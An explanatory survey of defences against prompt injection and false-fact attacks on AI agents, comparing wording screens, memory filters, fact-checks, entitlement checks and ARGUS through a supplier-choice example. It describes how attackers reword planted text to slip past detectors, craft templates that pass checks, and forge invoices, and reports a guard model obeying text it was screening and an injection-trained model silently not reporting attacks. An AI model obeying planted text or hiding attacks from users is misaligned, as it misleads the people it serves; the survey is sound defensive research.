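With the isolator, at least one single-belief text still succeeded in 31.6 of the 90 cases, averaged across models, down from 51.4 without a defence. Attacks on the goal succeeded in only 4.8 cases.

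Spotlighting and Sandwich left all the planted text in the context. Spotlighting hardly changed the average success of false statements about the current state. This makes sense if the model treats a marked passage as data, because false data can still mislead it. Sandwich worked better, but it also made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to call the planted text manipulative. In the logged runs, the share in which the model followed the text fell from 12.0% to 5.4%, while the share with no visible reaction rose from 43.4% to 71.0%. With Sandwich, the purchasing manager might get the right supplier more often but hear less often that another supplier had tried to interfere.

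### What happened when the wording changed

An attacker who knows about a detector can reword the attack. To test this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the planted texts for up to three rounds to get them past a test detector. Each rewritten text had to target the same belief and still justify the harmful outcome. The detector was a model that saw the email, review or other item containing the planted text but not the user's request.

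| Belief | Detected before | Detected after | Success against the isolator before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 98.9% | 74.3% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| The meaning of a value | 80.9% | 44.3% | 9.3% | 6.1% |
| The current state | 66.3% | 31.9% | 12.2% | 9.8% |

The success rates are averages over four of the five models, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table. The rewrites got past the test detector much more often, but they barely helped attacks on the goal and made false facts less successful, perhaps because the milder wording was also less persuasive. The gap between commands and false facts remained, so the original phrasing alone does not explain it.

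The experiment does not show that the isolator can withstand a determined attacker, because the rewriting aimed to fool the test detector rather than the isolator and did not try to make the attacks more successful. An attacker who knows how a detector works can evade it. One of Munirathinam's detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he rewrote them with knowledge of its scoring rules. In a separate test, another of his detectors missed all 20 rewritten attacks, but his full set of detectors still caught them all, though 20 attacks is a small sample.

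### Screening records before storage

A platform with precompiled records can screen a supplier's note once, when it stores the note, instead of every time an agent reads it. The skill-file experiment showed that a model rewriting documents at that stage can keep a planted instruction and make it look like legitimate documentation. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system he develops, and found that false facts are even harder to catch.

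Aegis passes each new memory through four checks. The first checks its length and structure, the second searches for passwords and other secrets, and the third matches patterns typical of injections. The fourth uses a language model to classify the text, but only in certain cases, such as when the text comes from an untrusted source. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as that model, Aegis detected 83.2% of a sample of 250 indirect injections.

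Karunanidhi then added false memories to a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions from past conversations. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges containing a wrong answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false memory gave the number as 15. None of the 360 exchanges contained an instruction, and Aegis refused none of them. They made up 1.2% of the stored material, but the assistant's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0% when no other defence was active.

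Karunanidhi argues that better screening of the same kind would not solve the problem, because telling a true statement from a false one generally requires evidence from outside the text. Suppose a screen sees only the text x. The same sentence then gets the same treatment whether or not it is true:

P(flag | x, true) = P(flag | x, false)

If D writes "listed prices exclude a handling fee", the screen can't check whether the fee exists. It can only use differences in how honest and dishonest suppliers tend to write. Such differences may explain why DRIFT's isolator removed about 30% of false facts while Aegis refused none. Zhang and colleagues' texts had to justify a particular decision, and some had headings that imitated official notices, whereas the false memories read like ordinary conversation. The isolator was also able to compare each text with the user's request.

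### Honest records that contain instructions

Stricter screening could catch more of D's attempts, but it would also remove more honest text. Zhang and colleagues, citing the AgentDyn benchmark, point out that useful outside material may contain instructions an agent must follow, especially when the agent learns how to do a task while doing it. A coding agent, for example, may need the steps in an installation guide. Supplier A might write "order before noon or allow an extra day" in its note, an instruction the purchasing manager would want to know about.

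The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the kind of text as well as on the screen. Karunanidhi compared several screens on the same injections, on ordinary text, and on 339 harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks.

| Screen | Indirect injections caught | False alarms on sentences with trigger words | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
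| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Aegis without a language model | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract reports an 83.2% detection rate alongside a 1.5% false alarm rate, but the 1.5% rate is for the version without a language model.

A high false-alarm rate can cost an agent much of its usefulness. In the AgentDojo test by Shi and colleagues, a DeBERTa classifier flagged 28.4% of clean tool results, and the agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did with no defence. The cost also grows with the number of records an agent reads. If a screen wrongly flags a share f of honest records, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n honest records is

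1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At the DeBERTa classifier's false-positive rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of five clean notes is 81%, assuming errors are independent. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results, which makes the same chance 2.8% for five notes and 43% for a hundred.

Supporters of screening can argue that it takes few resources and stops the most common attacks with little loss of useful work. DRIFT's isolator removed something from a legitimate result in 3.8% of GLM-5's runs and 4.8% of Sonnet 4.5's, but the agents nearly always recovered the missing text. Across all five models, the isolator raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 83.7% to 93.3%, and it did not lower completion when there was no attack. The measured loss of useful work is therefore small when strong models do the screening. However, the results do not separate out false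 alarms on legitimate records that contain instructions, so they may understate the problem for an agent that depends on such records.

The Aegis checks that don't use a language model take tens of microseconds per record, compared with roughly 200 milliseconds for the trained classifiers, so a platform could easily run them on every record. But their patterns for injections caught none of the 250 indirect attacks. All 155 detections came from the check for secrets, which flags text resembling passwords or keys, and D's note would contain no such text. PromptArmor and DRIFT's isolator are better suited to commands like D's, but they need additional model calls.

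Zhang and colleagues say that existing benchmarks mostly use planted instructions, but these may be more or less common in real attacks. Attackers could also switch to planting false facts if screening made instructions less profitable.

The purchasing agent can use stricter screening than the coding agent. Its choice should depend on the platform's fields, so if a screen wrongly deletes A's remark about ordering before noon, the agent can still select A and the manager loses only the remark. If the same screen deleted a necessary installation step, the coding agent might not be able to finish the installation.

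## Guards that check facts and who may state them

Some guards use information beyond supplier D's note, unlike a screen that reads only the note. A fact-checking guard compares a claim with other evidence before the agent relies on it. An entitlement check tests whether D may make claims about the subject, regardless of whether the claim is true.

### False information without instructions

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues for fact-checking. He says an attacker can steer an agent with biased, misleading or false information, without planting any instruction, and calls this an attack by content.

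In one of his examples, an agent is looking for cheap flights. A seller could write on its website that its tickets cost £100 and that the agent must ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. It could instead write that its tickets cost £100 and that it refunds 90% of the price after three days, which contains no instruction. The agent should probably buy there if the refund is real, but if it isn't, the seller has cheated the user.

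An agent that resisted all persuasion would be useless for this task, because its job is to act on what it finds, so it has to work out which information to reject. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting deception from a text's form alone. Like Karunanidhi, he concludes that detecting deception takes outside evidence, and he suggests that agents borrow methods from automated fact-checking, which tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers in software.

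His proposed process has five steps:

1. **Choose the claims.** Searching for evidence costs time and money, so the agent checks only claims that matter. D's remark about its showroom can go unchecked, but not a claim that changes the price comparison.
2. **Find evidence.** The agent searches other documents, including fact-checks that somebody has already published, since misleading claims often recur.
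3. **Judge the sources.** It looks for evidence about who is making the claim and how reliable they are.
4. **Judge the truth.** It weighs the evidence and decides whether to believe the claim.
5. **Report.** It tells the user what it accepted or rejected and why, so the user has a chance to notice a mistake.

Schlichtkrull says that the fourth step needs a rule for claims with no evidence either way. This rule would decide whether the agent accepts D's handling fee if nobody else had written about it. An agent that believes unrefuted claims would accept the fee, while one that rejects unsupported claims would reject both the fee and supplier A's honest remark about ordering before noon.

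### Fact-checks supplied in advance

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 60 fictional scenarios that he generated with Claude Opus 4 and edited for plausibility. The scenarios covered charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and worthless products, with ten on each. Each prompt gave the model a user's task and a misleading passage supposedly returned by a search, such as an advertisement for a trading scheme with claimed monthly returns of 8–12%. The model had to say whether it should pass this text on to the user.

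The table shows how often the models said yes. The averages come from the paper's results for individual models.

| Added to the prompt | Lowest rate | Average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| Source warning | 0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

Without help, the models passed on nearly every passage about fake charities and about 98% of those about worthless products. Adding both kinds of evidence reduced the rate to zero for eight of the 19 models.

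However, Schlichtkrull gave the models this evidence. For each scenario, the prompt included a prepared sentence refuting the passage, labelled "fact-check", and a critical description of the passage's source, labelled "source warning". The experiment therefore skips the first three steps and makes the fourth much easier. It shows that models often act on a correct refutation when they have one, but not that they could produce one themselves.

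Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated systems correctly judge only 60–65% of real-world claims. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent obtained a correct refutation for 60% of the misleading passages and nothing for the rest. With the averages above, it would pass on

0.6 × 39% + 0.4 × 88% ≈ 59%

of them. The real figure could be worse, because a mistaken fact-check may support a false claim, and attackers can also plant false evidence where the system searches.

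All 60 passages were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 78.3% to 3.3% when it received a fact-check, but the experiment can't show how many true passages it would also have rejected. The source warnings worked better than the fact-checks on every model, but they have the same problem. A warning about a source gives the model a reason to reject everything from it, including anything true.

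Telling a model to be sceptical had a smaller effect. Schlichtkrull gave Grok 3 the prompt that xAI uses for it on X, which includes advice not to trust sources blindly. The model relayed 65% of the passages with that advice and 70% without it, a difference of three scenarios. When the prompt also contained a fact-check, the advice reduced the rate from about 34% to 23%, perhaps because the fact-check gave the model a basis for scepticism.

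### Comparing a claim with a structured field

In the purchasing agent's case, a guard can check some claims against the platform's structured fields without searching the web. It extracts a claim from a supplier's note, finds the record and field it concerns, and compares the claimed value with the recorded one. If D writes that A takes more than 20 days to deliver, the guard finds 10 days in A's delivery field and flags the claim.

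Louck and colleagues, who showed that one false sentence about a competitor can change which software package an agent installs, also tested this kind of check on the field for a package's latest release date. They found that the result depended on how precise the claim was.

| What the claim states | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A bound, such as "after" or "before" a date | 40 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
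| An exact value | 25 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Exact values can cause problems because people often state dates loosely. If a description gives only the month of a release, the software may pick a day in that month and compare it with the exact date in the field. A true claim can then appear to be off by about fifteen days. A looser comparison would accept such claims, but it would also let small lies through.

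These error rates matter more when most claims are true. If one claim in ten were false, about 82% of the flags on bounds would be correct, compared with 12% of the flags on exact values. A platform that deleted every flagged exact value would mostly be deleting true statements.

The larger limitation is that the guard can only check claims about fields that exist. Of the 72 false claims in the package experiment, 48 contained no term that named a structured field. A typical one said that a competitor "was retired from active development", but no package registry has a field for what a project's developers intend to do. D's claim about a handling fee has no matching field either. Checking fields would stop D from lying about A's delivery time, but D could instead lie about something the platform doesn't record.

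### Checking the speaker's entitlement

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a source has "standing" to make a claim, which doesn't require establishing whether the claim is true. A publisher has standing to say what its own package does, but not to say that a competitor has abandoned theirs. Checking whether the publisher owns the competitor's package takes only a lookup, while checking whether the package has been abandoned may require information that nobody has collected.

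Their check represents a claim by four items: the speaker s, the subject u that the claim is about, the property p that it describes, and the value v that it gives. The rule is

admissible(s, u, p, v) = true if s = u or s ∈ Authority(p), and false otherwise

Authority(p) lists the parties that the platform trusts to state property p for others. The value v appears in the claim but does not affect the verdict, so the verdict is the same whether the claim is true or false.

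In the paper's worked example, the description of the package poolwarden includes the claim that a rival package, connreef, "was frozen upstream", meaning its developers had stopped work on it. Here s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is the state of maintenance and v is "frozen". The speaker isn't the subject, and the registry hasn't authorised poolwarden to report on the maintenance of other packages. The rule therefore returns false, and the guard removes the sentence without checking whether connreef is frozen. The rest of the description stays because it is about poolwarden itself.

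On the trading platform, D could still write that its own chairs arrive in nine days, but not that A often delivers late. The claim that "listed prices exclude a handling fee" is harder to catch. It should fail the rule, because D has no authority over what other suppliers' prices include. But the guard looks for claims about another record in the set, and this sentence names no supplier, so a language model may fail to recognise that it is about D's rivals.

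The rule is a simple comparison, so most errors arise when a model extracts the four items from prose. The platform's existing data on who published each record supplies the speaker. In the experiments, a model separate from the agent read one description at a time, without the user's request or the competing description, and looked for claims about others. Another model call located the sentence to remove.

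An early version of that second call followed instructions in the text it was meant to examine. The text included the agent's task, and the model carried out the task instead of looking for the sentence. After Louck and colleagues marked off the text and told the model to ignore the task, it removed the user's own selection criterion in 6 of 28 deletions. They fixed this by taking the task out of the text.

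The entitlement check also removes true statements. Suppose supplier C discovers that D forged its fire-safety certificate and says so in its note. The guard would delete the warning because C has no authority over D's certificate. Louck and colleagues consider suppressing genuine security warnings the most important risk in deployment. Their remedy is to add recognised security teams to the authority list for such claims, and the trading platform could similarly add fire inspectors. But competitors may notice a problem first, and they would have to persuade one of those authorities to report it.

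### Results on honest entries and attacks

Honest descriptions rarely triggered the check. Louck and colleagues ran it on 645 pairs of real entries, 353 from the npm package registry and 292 from Amazon product listings, and it flagged six (0.9%). Three of the five flagged npm descriptions made claims about another package, such as "runs faster" than its rival. The other two npm flags came from confusion over package names. Removing the text of each of the five entries did not change the agent's choice.

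A second model flagged a similar share of a common set of 600 pairs, 0.7% compared with the first model's 1.0%. But only two of the eight pairs flagged by either model were flagged by both. A platform could therefore estimate how often the guard will intervene, but it shouldn't put much weight on any single verdict.

The main comparison used 131 attacks that had succeeded on two undefended models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 348 honest npm pairs.

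| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement check, then delete the flagged sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Entitlement check, then delete the whole description | 131 | 0 |
| Delete every description | 131 | 40 (11.5%) |
| AttriGuard | 7 (5.3%) | 24 (6.9%) |

AttriGuard weakens a piece of retrieved text and checks whether the agent's decision changes. This is a poor test for package descriptions, which are supposed to affect the decision. Deleting every description works, but it also removes honest information. The entitlement check avoids most of that loss. When it deleted only flagged sentences, it removed text from 3 of the 348 honest pairs.

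The check's success rate is high partly because the researchers built every attack to contain a claim about a competitor. The check also caught all 20 false claims in a set worded by another model, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the phrasing of the original attacks.

Deleting the sentence was less effective on a wider group of models. Across 12 models, 44 of 426 successful attacks (10.3%) still led the model to choose the attacker's package after the deletion. The planted sentence can't explain all of these, because 28 wrong choices remained even when the researchers deleted the whole description. One model, for example, repeatedly mistook the earlier of two release dates for the later one. Louck and colleagues had predicted that the attack would survive on at most one model, but it survived on seven, or five after they allowed for such mistakes.

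### Labels that name the speaker

A gentler option is to leave the text in place and tell the agent who wrote it. Louck and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by presenting each description as a quotation from its publisher. They also tested a general warning that nobody had verified statements about other packages, and a note around the suspect sentence telling the agent not to let that sentence determine its choice.

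| Treatment | Successful attacks, of 72 | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
| Name the publisher and add a warning | 51 | 9.3% |
| Mark the suspect sentence | 3 | 2.8% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |

Naming the publisher didn't stop any of the attacks. In its replies, the model would cite one package's documentation as the source for the claim that the other had been retired, and then treat the retirement as a fact, even though knowing the source was enough to discount the claim.

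Marking the sentence worked much better, but the three remaining attacks show a risk in adding official-looking notes. In one reply, the model mistook the platform's note about the claim for a registry warning about the honest package, so the note gave the attacker's claim more authority.

These results come from one model, on which the attack always worked without a defense, so labels might help more on other models. Zhang and colleagues found that explaining authority to the agent in advance helped somewhat. On their task-tampering benchmark, a general prompt that ranked system settings, user instructions and tool results reduced average attack success from 17.0% to 12.8%. A prompt written for each setting reduced it to 8.9%, and agents still completed 99.3% of ordinary tasks.

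Under the office version of that second prompt, an outside party's documents have authority only over that party's own information, which is close to the entitlement rule. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the prompts contain the same principles they used to build the cases, so the results may overstate how well such prompts would work elsewhere. The agent also has to apply the rule itself, whereas code enforces the restriction in Louck's system for stored memories, which records each item's origin when it is written.

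### Attacks outside the rule

Louck and colleagues gave an adaptive attacker a description of the entitlement check, a pattern-based check, and the gap between them. The attacker produced 30 templates for planted text, 27 of which passed both checks on every package tried. But text that passed the checks usually lost its influence. When the researchers ran 29 of the templates on gpt-oss-120b, the planted text changed only 6 of 348 choices (1.7%). One text that passed the checks hinted at a huge number of downloads without giving a figure.

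They also rewrote the original false claims in three ways. Attributing a claim to an anonymous third party kept 94.4% of its effect, and splitting it over two sentences kept 81.9%, but the check flagged all of these texts. Turning the claim into a question got past the check in 3 of 72 cases and changed no choices.

The attacker optimised its templates to pass the checks, not to change the agent's choice. A search that rewarded both might find better attacks, so the 1.7% is not an upper limit.

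An attacker can also choose a kind of text that the rule doesn't cover. Louck and colleagues name two:

- **Claims about the attacker's own option.** ToolHijacker, a published attack, optimises the description of the attacker's own tool. The speaker and the subject are the same, so the rule admits the text. The one attack that survived sentence deletion in the main comparison also contained a second sentence about the attacker's own package.
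- **Rules for choosing.** An injected criterion, such as "prefer suppliers with long experience", isn't a claim about any record. It has no subject for the rule to check.

D could therefore falsely claim that its chairs last twice as long as ordinary ones. To detect this, the platform would need evidence from tests or previous buyers, so it would face the difficulties of fact-checking again.

### Checking the evidence behind an action

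A guard can examine the reasons for an action when the agent proposes it, instead of judging each claim separately. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a guard in *ARGUS*, meant for requests that require the agent to follow information it finds, such as "pay my latest electricity bill".

ARGUS trusts the system prompt and the user's request, and a model derives three limits from the request that no action may exceed. As the agent reads, another model divides each new text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage can be labeled anomalous because it conflicts with the task or because nothing the agent has already read supports it. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in place because many are harmless unless an action depends on them.

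When the agent proposes a call that would change something, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages is anomalous, a model checks whether the benign ones alone would justify the argument. ARGUS also compares the whole action with the three limits. If either check fails, ARGUS blocks the call and gives the agent a hint for another attempt. Suppose the electricity bill contains a planted note asking for a second payment to another account as a service charge. The rest of the bill supports only the first payment, so ARGUS should block the second.

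For the purchasing agent, ARGUS should label D's handling-fee claim anomalous if no trusted source mentions the fee. Without that claim, the platform's fields don't justify choosing D, so ARGUS should block the selection. This works only if the developer classifies selection as a call that changes something, because ARGUS lets read-only calls run unchecked. ARGUS also audits the agent's tool calls but not what it tells the user, so D could still get a false statement about A into the message to the manager.

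Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, as both agent and guard. ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 92.5% to 87.5%. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. The success rate rose most for attacks through messages from other agents, from 2.5% to 15.0%. Such messages often include claims about what somebody else wants or has approved, so a false claim is hard to distinguish from a normal one.

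One of the rewritten attacks used a forged invoice. The attacker's account was the only payment information available, so the evidence was consistent and ARGUS allowed the payment. Weng and colleagues say that catching such forgeries requires other measures, such as signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons between records. A signature would expose an invoice from the wrong sender, but the package experiment showed that signatures do little against a genuine publisher who lies.

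ARGUS did less well on the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over five models, it reduced attack success from 17.0% with no defence to 9.8%, a reduction of 42%, compared with 87% in the original tests. The labelling of passages may be the weakest point. When Weng and colleagues removed that step, attack success on their own benchmark rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. If a model labels a false fact as ordinary evidence, the later checks will use it to justify the action. With ARGUS, false statements about the current state still succeeded 12.3% of the time, down from 18.6%, and attacks on the meaning of a value succeeded 7.6%, down from 12.4%.

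The agents completed 78.9% of ordinary tasks with ARGUS and 95.3% without a defence, so they lost about one in six of the tasks they would otherwise have finished. The loss varied greatly with the model, which served as both agent and guard. With ARGUS, GLM-5 completed 91.1% of ordinary tasks, and 9.1% of attacks on it succeeded. Only 5.7% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, but it completed just 66.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 98.9% without ARGUS.

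## Whether the two kinds of guard cover each other's gaps

Wording-based defences work best against commands, while checks on facts and entitlement work best against false claims. The trading platform could therefore run both kinds on supplier D's note and act if either one flags it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which attacks get past both and how much honest text either one flags.

### What each guard can detect

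The table compares a wording guard, a fact check that uses the platform's fields, and an entitlement check. The entries are deductions from how the guards work, not measured results. The last row assumes a platform where links between records determine what the agent reads, so an attacker can change what it reads by adding a link, without changing any record.

| Attack and example | Wording guard | Fact check | Entitlement check |
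|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction: "Select record D" | Usually fires, because the text is a command | Silent, because the text makes no claim | Silent, because the text makes no claim |
| False claim with a checkable field: "A takes more than 20 days" | Usually silent, because it reads like an ordinary remark | Fires, because A's field says 10 days | Fires, because D is writing about A |
| False claim without a field: "A often delivers late" | Usually silent, for the same reason | Silent, unless a wider search finds evidence | Fires, but would miss a false claim about D's own chairs |
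| True but selective statement: "All our May orders arrived on time", from a supplier that was late in June | Silent, because nothing in the wording is unusual | Silent, because the statement is true | Silent, because D is writing about itself |
| Changed criterion: "Experience matters more than price" | May fire if it reads like an instruction | Silent, unless it cites a rule the guard can look up | Silent, because it isn't about any supplier |
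| Planted link: a search for "reliable delivery" leads to genuine complaints about A | Silent, because every record reads normally | Silent, because every record is accurate | Silent, because each writer may make the claims in its record |

Together, the guards should catch most attacks in the first three rows. The others mostly get through, as do false claims about D's own chairs that the platform can't check. Schlichtkrull's definition of attacks by content also includes omitted details and biased accounts, which a test of truth can miss. The attacks that get through would need other measures. For example, code could rank suppliers on the fields alone, and the platform could show the agent every record instead of only those it reaches through links.

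### An illustration with invented rates

Suppose a wording guard catches 90% of instructions and 10% of false claims, while a fact guard catches 10% and 80%. If their misses are independent within each class, catch rates w and f combine to

1 − (1 − w)(1 − f)

| Attacks | Wording guard | Fact guard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| False claims | 10% | 80% | 82% |
| Equal mix | 50% | 45% | 86.5% |

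If a third class of attack that neither guard detects is as common as each of the other two, the joint detection rate falls to 57.7%. But attackers choose what they write, so no fixed mix of classes describes the risk, and neither guard ever catches an attacker who uses only the third class.

The independence assumption matters little here, because nearly all the gain comes from the guards being strong on different classes. Even if the weaker guard in each class caught nothing that the stronger one missed, the pair would still catch 85% of the equal mix.

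Two guards of the same kind are more likely to miss the same injected instructions than two guards of different kinds. If each catches 90% of instructions and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always match, together they miss 5.5%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports correlations of this size in a test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Misses were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. Nearly all the associations disappeared once the analysis allowed for some attacks being harder than others, so the defences may not have shared a specific weakness. A hard attack that gets past both guards still succeeds, whether or not they share a weakness.

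To measure joint failure, researchers have to give every guard the same text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for jailbreaks by taking the final prompts from a search against one safeguard and running them against all the others. Attacking each safeguard separately would show only whether they are vulnerable on the same topics.

Using both guards also raises the rate of false alarms. If one guard wrongly flags 2% of honest notes and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, together they flag 6.9%. For five honest notes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%.

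### Tests of combined guards

No published experiment appears to have tested a wording-based defence and a check against independent evidence, separately and together, against the same attacks on an agent that chooses between records. The case for combining them is therefore inferred from separate studies.

The closest test concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using documents that a search retrieved. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combined a detector of planted text with a factual check. The detector looked for suspicious phrases and formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and documents unlike the rest. The factual check estimated whether each document supported the model's answer. The system combined these results with a measure of agreement between documents to produce one trust score. The counts below are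 calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Configuration | Poisoned samples caught, of 15 | False alarms, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 8 | 2 |
| Factual check alone | 0 | 1 |
| Combined trust score | 6 | 0 |

The combination caught fewer attacks than the detector alone because the trust score partly averages its components, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. Flagging every sample that either component flagged would have kept all eight detections but added no new ones.

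The factual check's score of zero is weak evidence about fact-checking in general. If the model repeats a planted falsehood, the planted document supports the answer, so the check finds nothing wrong. The detector also looks for contradictions, so it isn't purely a wording guard. The combined system caught every planted instruction but none of the attacks that swapped a name or number in place. In a separate test on secure-coding advice, it caught 7 of 12 such swaps because they clashed with other documents, but about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms.

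*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a combination can depend on its wording guard. The system screens each document's text, ranks the retrieved documents by trust, and then compares the answers of three models from different companies. It reduced the success rate of a published attack that plants five false documents per question from 79% to 1%.

The researchers then changed only the format of the planted documents, removing a copy of the user's question from each and adding a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested passed the screen. Once past it, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. The three models could agree almost completely while nearly every attack succeeded, because they all read the same poisoned documents. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that using models from different vendors does not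 make the answers independent, but that having a model answer from each document separately would help.

A check against the platform's own fields would avoid this failure, because D can't write those fields. But the check can still depend on a step that reads D's prose. *RAGShield* (2026) combines signed documents with a check of numerical claims against other sources, and multiplies the layers' failure probabilities as if they were independent. The numerical check never runs on a number that the extraction software misses, so an attacker could defeat it by phrasing a number in a way the software doesn't recognise.

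Other published tests of combined guards largely leave open whether the guards stop false facts as well as commands. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that signed messages, input cleaning, restricted privileges and anomaly detection together cut attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%, but none of these layers checks facts. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) adds answer verification to pattern filters, but it checks answers against the dataset's own labels, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

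### Order, delay and the cost to honest users

If a flag from either check removes a sentence, the order of the checks doesn't affect which sentences survive, as long as both read the original note. Running pattern matching first is still more efficient, because it takes almost no time and the platform then needs model calls only for the remaining claims that could change a choice. Removing commands first also protects any language model that the fact check uses. Both checks should run before anyone summarises the note, because a summary can hide both a command and its source.

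The overhead varies widely. The entitlement check by Louck and colleagues needs one more model call and adds 13% overhead per decision. The combined system by Giri and colleagues adds about 14.7 seconds per question, making it roughly 17 times slower than ordinary RAG. With precompiled records, the platform can do most of this work when it stores a note, but it has to repeat a fact check whenever a relevant field changes.

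Guards have drawbacks besides delay. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the effects of four memory defences when nobody is attacking: a pattern filter, an origin check, a model that screens each turn of a conversation before storage, and a model that removes doubtful memories when the agent retrieves them. None of them uses outside evidence, so the study doesn't cover the drawbacks of fact-checking. The test used 255 questions about five long conversations, with three runs per condition.

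The pattern filter and the origin check never flagged anything, though the origin check couldn't have, because the conversations contained no information about origin. The screening model blocked 9 of 2,250 turns. The model that judged retrieved memories dropped only 2.2% of them, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. In a sample of 50 drops, only two had any justification in the memory's content. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, though only three of those changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

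Running all four defences increased token use by 4.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the study was too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points. The study also can't show whether stacked filters interact badly under attack. As Karunanidhi points out, attack success rates don't measure excessive blocking, so a platform has to measure it separately.

Bhowmik's results also show why false alarms may not be independent, although the 30% figure assumes they are. Each dropped memory was dropped 2.4 times on average, because the model judged it again on every retrieval and often repeated its mistake. If a platform screened notes only once, at storage, a mistake would be permanent. For example, if it wrongly deleted supplier A's remark about ordering before noon, no later buyer would see that remark.

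Adding a guard of the same kind can also cause more false alarms. When Munirathinam added a detector that recognises reworded attacks, the number of harmless sentences wrongly flagged rose from 3 to 13 out of 339.

### Guards that follow the text they check

A guard that uses a language model has to read D's note, so the note can influence the guard as well as the agent. An early version of Louck and colleagues' sentence-finding model failed this way by accident. If the guard and the agent use the same model, one piece of text may well fool both. Using a model from another vendor offers only limited protection, because earlier research has found that models from different vendors make correlated errors.

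Making the guard select-only can limit the damage. If it can return only "flag" or "pass", or the position of a sentence, it can't add text to the record, as a guard that rewrites the note could. D could still persuade it to return the wrong verdict, for example by claiming that the platform has already verified the note. The platform can reduce this risk by using a model only to extract the claim and ordinary code to compare it with the field.

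A model trained to resist injections may ignore them without warning anyone, so it isn't necessarily a good guard. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) asked an ordinary Llama model and a version of it trained to resist injections to summarise emails and report suspicious content. The emails contained 4,300 injections written by people. Neither model obeyed any of them, but the ordinary model reported 89.8% of them, while the trained version reported only 54.6%.

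### What to do after a flag

Deleting only the flagged sentence does the least damage overall. In Louck and colleagues' tests on honest package descriptions, deleting suspect sentences changed 0.9% and 2.6% of two models' choices, while deleting whole descriptions changed 12.7% and 21.0%. Of the 12 choices that changed after sentence deletion, four were judged worse, six neutral and two better. But an honest publisher whose text is flagged can lose much of it. Where the software removed something, only 28% of the description remained in one test and 42% in the other.

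Putting a visible warning around a suspect sentence can hurt an honest publisher more than deleting it. In the tests that used warnings, all ten honest choices that changed involved harmless self-descriptions that the software had marked by mistake. The warning made the agent distrust the whole entry, whereas deletion would have removed only that sentence.

Removing the entire record also removes a valid option. If a false alarm excluded A, the company would have to buy from C at a full cost of $10,400 instead of $10,000. On a platform where outsiders can review suppliers, D could also exploit this response by planting an obvious command in a review of A so that the guard removes A from the list.

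Asking the manager preserves the options, but at the invented false-alarm rates, about three in ten ordinary purchases would trigger a question. The manager may also not know whether a handling fee exists, in which case it would be better to ask the platform. The safest routine for the purchasing agent is probably to delete the flagged sentence before the comparison, keep the record and its fields, and ask only if the disputed claim could change the choice. Code could then attach the deleted sentence to the final message, with D's name and the reason for the flag.

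### Claims that no available check can settle

Some researchers doubt that any set of guards could be complete. *Caging the Agents* (2026) calls prompt injection a structural feature of language models, because the models don't separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would apply even to a model that separated the two perfectly. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can recognise the approval as a claim and still not know whether it is true.

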